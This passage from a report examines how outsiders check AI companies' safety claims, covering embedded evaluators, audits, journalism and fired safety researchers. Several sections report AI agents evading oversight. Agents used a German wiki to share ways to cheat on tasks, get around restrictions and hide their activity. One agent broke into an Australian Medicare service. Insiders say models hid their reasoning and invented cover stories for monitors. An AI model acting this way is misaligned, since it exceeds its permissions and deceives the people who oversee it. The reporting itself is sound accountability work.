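- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.
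- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns.

Transluce, one of the four groups, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable to" that of an employee. This is the clearest evidence that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee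 not on an approved list.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work there, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part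 of the agreement.

Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the same rule had applied to METR's investigation, METR could have published almost nothing about the July attack, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal model. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which has power over releases. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI declined.

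Goodfire's role looks the least like an independent check. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. He welcomes the programme as a whole but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment, which seems right for now. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether OpenAI means to keep that commitment.

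### Auditing a company against its framework

None of these assessments is a full audit of whether a company followed its safety framework. The best-developed proposal for such an audit comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues describe a scale of assurance levels. At the lowest level, auditors have limited time and access. At the highest, they continuously verify a company's claims and assume that it may be trying to deceive them.

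In 2025, Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed a narrower third-party compliance review, in which a company would hire an outsider to check whether it had followed its framework. They set out options for who does the review, what reviewers see and how much they publish, from a minimal version that companies could adopt at once to a more demanding one. They expected reviews to improve compliance but warned about the cost and the risk of leaking sensitive information. In its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had already promised a review of this kind about once a year, but it would cover only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

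An auditor could have helped settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by asking for OpenAI's drafts and emails from 2025. These might have shown whether anyone had mentioned long-range autonomy as a condition of the cybersecurity clause before a model triggered it.

The main objection is that passing an audit proves little if the company's rules are weak. A company could write a framework it can hardly fail, pay for an audit and advertise the result. A good audit would still catch a company that lied about its tests or quietly skipped them. But the audit would be more useful if the auditor also judged whether the rules were adequate, or measured the company against someone else's standard.

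Lawmakers have been reluctant to require independent audits. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required them annually, but the governor vetoed it. A draft of SB 53 also included an audit requirement, but the final version did not. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a company searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require the Department of Energy to run a mandatory testing programme for advanced models. Companies would no longer choose their evaluator, but the programme would mainly test models rather than audit whether companies keep their promises.

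### Researchers without a contract

Most researchers never get an invitation from a developer to test its models. If a company publishes its model weights, researchers can download the model and test it without permission, as METR did with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Otherwise they have to use the same product as everyone else and accept the company's terms of service.

AI developers' terms of service commonly forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards or seeking dangerous information. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will help with a biological weapon has to do both. The company's automated systems may not be able to tell the researcher from a criminal, and may close the account during the study.

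Researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, ruling that someone entitled to use part of a system does not break it merely by using that part for a forbidden purpose. Asking a chatbot forbidden questions is therefore probably not a federal crime. Opening a new account after a ban, or getting past a technical barrier, is riskier. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing. It is also unclear whether a study of deception or bias counts as security research.

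In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a safe harbour for research. Companies would publicly promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow rules on privacy and responsible disclosure, and not to suspend their accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

The second promise is harder to keep, because anyone the company catches misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or that the company could offer an independent appeal after a suspension. Advance approval would protect the company better, but it might exclude people without a university post, including some who find the most flaws.

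Existing programmes offer part of this protection. OpenAI and Anthropic give some researchers free or subsidised access and pay rewards for reporting certain flaws. HackerOne, which runs such reward schemes for many companies, published a standard safe-harbour promise for AI research in January 2026 that any company can adopt. But reward schemes can require researchers to keep quiet. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to approved testers who could defeat its safeguards against biological misuse with a single reusable prompt, and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Such testing helps OpenAI repair its safeguards, but the public does not learn from it whether they worked. There was good reason to keep the prompts secret, but much less reason to keep secret how many testers succeeded.

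### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Groups that only read and criticise a company's documents don't need its permission, but they can still face legal costs. In 2025, OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, who opposed its conversion into a for-profit company. It used the case to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project.

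Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena seeking, among other things, his private messages about SB 53, which Encode was then supporting. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI asked for information about the group's funding and its communications about the restructuring, and that insurers later refused to cover the group.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether Musk was coordinating them. Both groups denied that Musk funded them. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised his employer's conduct.

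Kwon's explanation justifies some questions to Encode, which had chosen to take a position in the lawsuit. It does much less to explain the request for messages about SB 53, a state bill that was not at issue in Musk's case. OpenAI may not have intended to intimidate anyone, but a small nonprofit still has to hire a lawyer to respond. The Midas Project continued its work and made its first allegation under SB 53 a few months later.

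## How journalists test safety claims

Outside evaluators examine a developer's systems on terms the developer has accepted. Journalists work without such terms, so the developer can't redact their findings or choose their questions, but they have to rely on insiders and public information.

A reporter testing a promise starts with its exact wording and the date it was in force. The reporter then looks for evidence of what the company did, either in an internal document or from several people who know the facts independently. Ten employees who read the same internal message are in effect one source. If the evidence contradicts the promise, the reporter asks the company about the contradiction, gives it time to respond, and publishes the answer. The company may confirm that a document is genuine, correct a mistake, or change its practice, as OpenAI did after Vox reported on its exit agreements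 in 2024.

### Meta's chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025, Reuters published parts of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. Staff and contractors used it to decide which answers to accept when they built and trained Meta's chatbots. The Reuters story, which Global News ran as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, reported that the rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

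Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages on children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which forbid sexualised role play between adults and minors. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently.

The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. A company can call such behaviour a malfunction, but that is hard to believe once a reporter has the document containing the rule that permits it. The document does not show how often chatbots talked to children this way. It says that acceptable answers are not necessarily ideal, but this is a weak defence because trainers have little reason to correct an answer that the rules allow.

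Meta removed the passages on romantic role play with children after Reuters sent its questions and before the story ran, but left other passages that Reuters had flagged. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, which collects the prize-winning coverage, records that chatbots could still give false information and engage in romantic role play with adults. One example in the rules let a chatbot tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals. Meta would not give Reuters the revised document, so the public has to rely on the company's account of what it now contains.

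The day after the story ran, Senator Hawley (2025) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, demanding that the company preserve its records and give Congress the relevant documents. He complained that Meta had made retractions only after the content came to light.

Nobody could have found these rules in what Meta published. The researchers who scored the White House commitments had even given Meta the point for protecting children. The software developer Willison (2025) understood why Meta kept the document confidential, but wrote that such documents are some of the best descriptions of how these systems should behave. If companies published them, outsiders could compare a chatbot's answers with its rules without waiting for a leak.

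### OpenAI's undisclosed incidents

A company can't control the traces its systems leave on other people's computers the way it can control its internal documents. In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents were using it as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing.

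The two researchers had reasons to think the agents were OpenAI's, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). About half the agents used names suggesting a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Both are weak evidence, since anyone can choose a name and many companies rent Microsoft's servers. The researchers also saw OpenAI employees visit the site repeatedly. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, adds stronger evidence: the agents stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities linked to OpenAI.

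Reuters then found two people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Before publication, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen, and that Reuters and the researchers had refused to share it. The complaint was fair as to the technical details, but OpenAI could have said without seeing the report whether it already knew that its agents had been using the wiki.

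The day after the story ran, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to several websites. In a statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the wiki incident "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared". It had traditionally treated misalignment as a research question to discuss in system cards, and it said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents.

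No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, and the company had published earlier examples of agents using the internet in unintended ways. But the explanation is incomplete. Nolan points out that OpenAI did not say when it learned of the activity, and the owners of a particular website cannot learn from a general example in a system card that agents are using their site. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when, so OpenAI may have told a regulator well before the public knew.

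Four people told Reuters that some investigators at OpenAI wanted to look into a broader pattern of agent activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had "discouraged investigation of the incident". Both statements could be true if the lawyers supported an inquiry into one incident but opposed a wider one. Only internal messages or testimony could settle the disagreement.

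On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track and disclose misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also published six reports on cases from the previous six months. More incidents became public within days. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics service in June, read non-public files and written files to an internal server. OpenAI had told his government only on 10 September.

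An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, that the company did not know about the breach until a review in August. That explains most of the delay before the warning, but not the ten or more days between the discovery and the warning. Neither OpenAI nor the government had found evidence that the agent reached patient records. The government may have caused some of the later delay, since emails and texts used in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) revealed delays in Canberra.

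On 25 September, the New York Times reported on incidents involving the US education and commerce departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission that happened without OpenAI's knowledge. The Irish Times also published the article, under the title *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026). In it, Sam Altman conceded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents.

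"Meddle" may be too strong a word for some of this. NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself disclosed the activity that day and said its models had accessed publicly available information on two SEC websites, as well as census data. The company said it had found no changes to SEC systems and no use of SEC credentials.

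Together, the incidents are good evidence that OpenAI did not always know what its agents were doing, so they are relevant to the assurance of constant oversight that California's attorney general later accused the company of breaking. They are weaker evidence of deliberate concealment, because OpenAI could not have disclosed breaches it had not discovered. If Reuters's sources are right, the wiki incident is an exception.

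### Anonymous insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

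An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed that employees had these fears.

With so many sources, the worry is very likely widespread. Public statements also point to this, including one in September by Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". But the number of sources is weaker evidence that the models are uncontrollable, because the same few test results may have alarmed everyone. Mills does not give a test score or name a threshold that a model crossed.

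The story also doesn't show that either company broke a promise. Keeping a dangerous model from the public is what a safety framework is supposed to do, and the employees were mostly worried about what executives might do next. The story will be more useful if either company releases one of these models, because reporters can then ask what changed and compare the answer with the system card.

### A complaint about Google's AI Principles

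Google's AI Principles were specific enough to test until February 2025, when the company dropped its bans on weapons and certain surveillance. In August 2025, a former employee filed a confidential complaint with the SEC alleging that Google had violated both bans in 2024. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes the complaint and the internal documents attached to it.

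In July 2024, according to those documents, Google's cloud division received a support request from an Israel Defense Forces email address. The sender's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli company identified in the complaint as a military contractor. The customer wanted Google's Gemini model to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. Google staff made suggestions and ran internal tests. After several messages, the customer said the problem had resolved itself.

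Google denied breaking its principles. It said its staff had answered a general question with standard help-desk information, and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, too little for any "meaningful" use. The Post noted that one of Google's video services tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes a month and then charges 15 cents a minute. At that price, $200 would pay for about 22 hours of footage on top of the nearly 17 free hours. A small bill does not by itself rule out a military use, though the customer may have used a differently priced service.

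The principles made no exception for small customers either. Google's better argument is that answering a support request is different from pursuing a weapons project. The documents suggest that Google staff helped a customer whose purpose looked military, but not that anyone senior knew or approved. The complaint also links the work to Israel's operations in Gaza without citing specific evidence.

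The former employee argues that Google misled investors, because it had repeated its principles in federal filings. The SEC would have to show that the breach was material, which would be difficult with an account this small. The agency declined to comment, and a complaint does not automatically lead to an investigation.

### Selective leaks and motives

People who leak documents choose which ones to pass on. In November 2025, Reuters used other internal documents to report that Meta had projected about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Stone replied that the documents "present a selective view" and that the estimate wrongly included many legitimate advertisements. He declined to provide a corrected figure. Companies can make this objection to almost any leak, and it is often partly true, but it is more convincing when the company publishes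 what the leaker left out.

Sources also have motives. The former Google employee objected to what they saw as a double standard on Israel and Gaza. Some of the people who spoke to Axios may want a slowdown, and some may own shares that would gain value if investors believed the models were extraordinarily powerful. A motive can affect which documents and anecdotes reach a reporter, though it doesn't make a document false. Motives matter most when a story relies on anonymous opinions, as the Axios report largely does.

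Readers usually have to trust the reporter's choice of what to quote as well. Reuters quoted from a document of more than 200 pages, and someone who read only the quotations could not judge the rest. Meta at least confirmed that the passages were real. Readers could check more of the wiki researchers' work, because the researchers published their evidence and the edits were on a public site. But reporters sometimes have a good reason to withhold a document, because a copy can reveal who leaked it.

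### Protecting sources

Reporter's privilege is a journalist's right to refuse to identify a source in court. A law that grants it is called a shield law, and California has one of the strongest. Under the state's constitution and evidence code, a judge cannot hold journalists in contempt for refusing to name a source or hand over unpublished material. However, a criminal defendant's right to a fair trial can override this protection, and it is weaker when the journalist is being sued.

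Apple went to court to find out who had leaked details of an unreleased product to websites that published them. In 2006, a California appeals court refused to make the sites' publishers or an email provider reveal the source. An AI developer trying to trace a leaked safety report in a California court would face the same obstacle.

Congress has never passed a federal shield law. The House approved one in January 2024, but the Senate did not. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution does not excuse reporters from testifying before a grand jury, which decides whether to bring criminal charges. Many federal courts recognise a limited privilege in civil cases, where the judge weighs the need for the information against the harm to newsgathering. A company that sues a leaker in federal court under federal trade secrets law may therefore have a better chance of learning the source's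 name than in a California court.

An employer can often identify a source without the reporter's help. It can check who opened, downloaded or printed a document, and search work accounts for contact with journalists. It can also give each employee a slightly different copy. Elon Musk has said that Tesla once caught a leaker by varying the number of spaces between sentences in an email.

Asking for comment can expose a source too. In 2017, the news site The Intercept showed the US government a copy of a leaked intelligence report to check that it was genuine. Investigators saw from creases that the copy had been printed. They found that six people had printed the report, and that one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer. She was sentenced to more than five years in prison. Reporters can reduce this risk by describing a document to the company instead of sending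 a copy, but even a description may identify the source if only a few people had access to the document.

AI companies also investigate employees' contacts with people who are not journalists. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, an accusation they dispute. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three whistleblower advocates, reports that one of the fired researchers was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Shield laws would not have helped him, because they protect journalists from having to name their sources but do not stop an employer from firing a source it has identified. An employee in that position has to rely on whistleblower law, which may not cover a conversation with a reporter.

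## Employees who raise concerns and what happened to them

Employees can see parts of a company's safety work that never appear in a system card. An engineer may see unedited test results, notice that managers have cut a month of testing to a week, or watch a colleague object to a release and be overruled.

Employees can sometimes see that their company has broken a public promise. OpenAI's superalignment team was looking for ways to control AI systems smarter than people, and in July 2023 the company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured. Outsiders could not see how much the team received. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team, later said that OpenAI had broken the promise.

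An employee who thinks the company is breaking a promise will usually object to a manager first. That is the quickest way to fix an honest mistake, but the manager may be the person who cut the testing. The board can overrule executives, though it gets most of its information from them. A regulator can demand documents, but it may have no power over a voluntary promise. A reporter can make the problem public within days, but talking to one puts the employee's job at more risk. An employee can also resign and speak openly, but then loses access to new evidence and often gives up shares.

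### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI fired the researchers Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the two were accused of leaking information, but could not establish what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner gave his side two months later on a podcast, which Mowshowitz summarised.

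Aschenbrenner said he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop spies, especially Chinese ones, from stealing its models and research secrets. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to the board. The human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist.

By his account, OpenAI later searched his messages and found a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He said he had removed the confidential parts first. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, a timescale he said was already public. It also accused him of being unhelpful during the investigation because he couldn't remember who had received the document.

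Aschenbrenner's most serious claim is that OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written the security memo. Employers rarely admit to punishing an employee for raising concerns, and only his word supports his claim. An OpenAI spokesperson later told the New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure, and the company disputed his description of its security.

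Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he shared a document with outsiders, but disagree about whether this was a serious offence. He said such exchanges were normal at the company. OpenAI dismissed him just before he would have gained shares worth close to $1 million. Mowshowitz thought that if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete, which is a lot to assume, the leaking charge was "at best a pretext".

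### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. One of the organisers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put his OpenAI shares at risk by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company.

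The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did little for them, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of vested pay or shares for making it;
2. a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
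3. a culture that lets employees criticise openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, as did two who had left. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name. He said he had nothing particular to warn about but wanted the right to warn to be in place before anyone needed it.

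Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the letter's signatories had offered few details, but accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain why. In the accompanying New York Times article, Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time but later acknowledged a test in India that its joint safety board with OpenAI had not approved. OpenAI replied that rigorous debate about AI was crucial and set up an anonymous hotline for staff.

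The fourth demand was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, wrote that it would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". He argued that researchers had long been free to discuss the dangers of AI in public, with their leaders' support, because they respected a rule against sharing confidential information. He feared that if they broke that rule, they would lose the trust that let them speak freely.

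The demand was narrower than Achiam suggested. The signatories agreed that, once there was an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees would use it first. They also agreed that employees should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily. But they did not say who would decide that a process was inadequate or had failed. In practice the employee would often decide, so part of his objection is still valid.

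AI companies also have secrets worth protecting. A leaked training method could help a rival or a hostile government build a dangerous model sooner. In his memo, Aschenbrenner urged OpenAI to guard its secrets better. If executives expect leaks, they may show raw test results to fewer people, so fewer employees could notice a broken promise. Secrecy is much harder to justify for a fact such as a skipped test, which an employee can report without revealing how any model works.

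### The executive who opposed an erotica feature

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that she had also raised concerns about child safety and was fired within weeks of her objections.

OpenAI said it had fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

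The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that the allegation was invented. An executive can be right about a product and still have treated a colleague unfairly. To judge the case, an outsider would need the colleague's complaint, any witnesses' accounts and the date OpenAI began to investigate. A company has good reason to keep these records private, since they concern at least one person who did not choose to be part of a public dispute.

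### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak studied whether people can still monitor the reasoning of advanced models and was the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment and also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

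Most of the dates below come from Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | The Information publishes an article on security concerns about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model |
| 12 September | Sam Altman promises outside evaluators "employee-like access" |
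| 29 September | OpenAI's president signs the Accord, which calls for an independent auditor or evaluator |
| 1 October | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has fired the three researchers |
| 7 October | An OpenAI research leader defends the decision in a memo to staff |
| 8 October | The researchers publish a joint letter and their own accounts |
| 9 October | OpenAI repeats publicly that they broke its policies |

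OpenAI first said that the three researchers had handled information outside company procedures (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)). A week later, the company added that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

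The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not describe any specific act or link the firings to METR. It told NPR that the three had each broken policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. That wording suggests that some of the alleged misconduct involved the evaluator.

Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job. He said OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. According to Korbak, OpenAI said the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but it did not tell him which communication it meant and put nothing in writing.

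Balesni had been working with people at other AI companies on a shared commitment to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, and denied sharing any. According to the researchers' joint letter, he had coordinated the work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

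Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her because she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she said she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She said she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

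### The letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to three groups responsible for safety at the company, including the committee that can stop a model's release. They denied being the source of The Information's article and argued that it had damaged their work. They mentioned a rumour that they had shared a memo written for the board, and said OpenAI had never asked them about it.

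Most of the letter is about what OpenAI should do next. The researchers asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and not to use the firings as a reason to end its work with METR. They wanted clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked OpenAI not to build models that are harder to monitor while its safety depends on monitoring.

That last request concerned a current problem. Monitors read models' chains of thought for signs of cheating or deception, and Korbak had been investigating why those of Astra-type models had become harder to monitor. Koch and two co-authors point out that OpenAI itself described GPT-6 Astra as harder to monitor, and that it released the model two days after its chief scientist said he wanted to prevent a race toward systems nobody can monitor. The details of such a problem matter to both the public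 and competitors. A company could want them kept quiet because they were embarrassing, because they revealed how it builds its models, or both.

OpenAI said it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. The research leader wrote in the memo to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

Neither side disputes that OpenAI fired all three researchers, that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, or that Korbak's job included talking to METR. Wang acknowledges opening the executive's email. The sides disagree about whether the researchers broke any policy and whether OpenAI's stated reasons were its real ones.

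The public doesn't know what Korbak told METR, what Balesni sent to people at other companies, or which written rules applied at the time. METR could explain part of what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR. Nobody has publicly identified the source of The Information's article. OpenAI has not publicly accused the three of that leak, but it may have suspected them, which would explain why they denied it at such length.

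The researchers acknowledged that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", which helps both sides. Employees could hardly violate a clear policy while the company was still writing it, but OpenAI surely had general rules about confidential information before the investigation, and an employee who was unsure how they applied could have asked. Balesni says he checked with his managers. The letter states only that Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they stood.

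At the end of October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The letter puts political pressure on OpenAI but does not require it to reinstate anyone or release its evidence. The October coverage mentions no lawsuit or formal complaint by the researchers, though a complaint to a regulator can remain confidential.

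The researchers' fear about METR came only partly true. The firings did not end OpenAI's relationship with METR, which it named as one of its outside assessors in November, but the assessors got less access than Altman had promised. Apollo's staff may talk freely with employees on an approved list. This rule is at least clearer than the one Korbak and Balesni appear to have had, but it makes frank conversations with anyone else less likely.

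### Why retaliation is hard to prove

An employer that wants to get rid of a critic can usually find another reason to do so. Someone who works with outsiders sends thousands of messages a year, under rules that managers may enforce loosely. Investigators who read all of those messages will probably find one that broke a policy. The violation can be real even if the company started looking only because the employee had become a nuisance.

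A useful test of retaliation is whether OpenAI would have fired a colleague who did the same thing as Aschenbrenner or Korbak but had never criticised the company. Knowing whether either of them broke a rule isn't enough to answer that. An outsider would also need to know how OpenAI treated other people who broke the rule, when it began to investigate, and who ordered the investigation. OpenAI holds most of those records, and fired employees lose access to company systems. Retaliation laws differ in how much of this the employee has to prove.

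The timing of a firing is weaker evidence of retaliation for safety staff than for most employees. Raising concerns is part of their job, so almost any fired safety researcher will have raised one recently. A sudden change in how the company treats the same conduct would be better evidence. If OpenAI had praised Korbak's work with METR in August and then fired him for it in October, his case would look much stronger. The researchers imply something like this when they write that conduct "considered normal last month" had become grounds for dismissal, but they published no messages that would show it.

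OpenAI's silence is also hard to interpret, because the company might be hiding a bad reason or protecting an executive's private email, an evaluator's work or a secret about its models. It could avoid most of the risk of exposing such information by giving each researcher a written explanation in private. Korbak says it gave him none, and Balesni publicly invited the company to write to him. Without an explanation, the researchers cannot answer the charge, but its absence does not prove that the charge is a pretext, since lawyers often advise employers to put as little as possible in writing.

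On the public evidence, Korbak and Balesni have a more plausible claim of retaliation than Wang. By their accounts, OpenAI objected to their contact with safety organisations, which was close to the centre of their work. Wang's email access gives the company a specific event to cite, although dismissal would be a harsh response to an accident she reported herself. The same investigation led to all three dismissals, for very different conduct. It might have been a thorough search for a leaker or a search for reasons to fire them, and OpenAI's internal records would probably show which.

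Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is a fair description of the firings, since nearly all the evidence is inside OpenAI. It is too strong for incidents that leave traces on other people's computers, as the agents on the German wiki did.

### Resigning and speaking

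Several employees have avoided doubt about why they left by resigning first and giving their own reasons. In the week that news of the January dismissal broke, a researcher quit OpenAI after two years and explained why in the New York Times. She had "deep reservations" about plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could be used to manipulate people.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. NPR reported that the attack on Hugging Face had contributed to an Anthropic researcher's resignation. The newsletter also included the views of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged current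 models to be low-risk.

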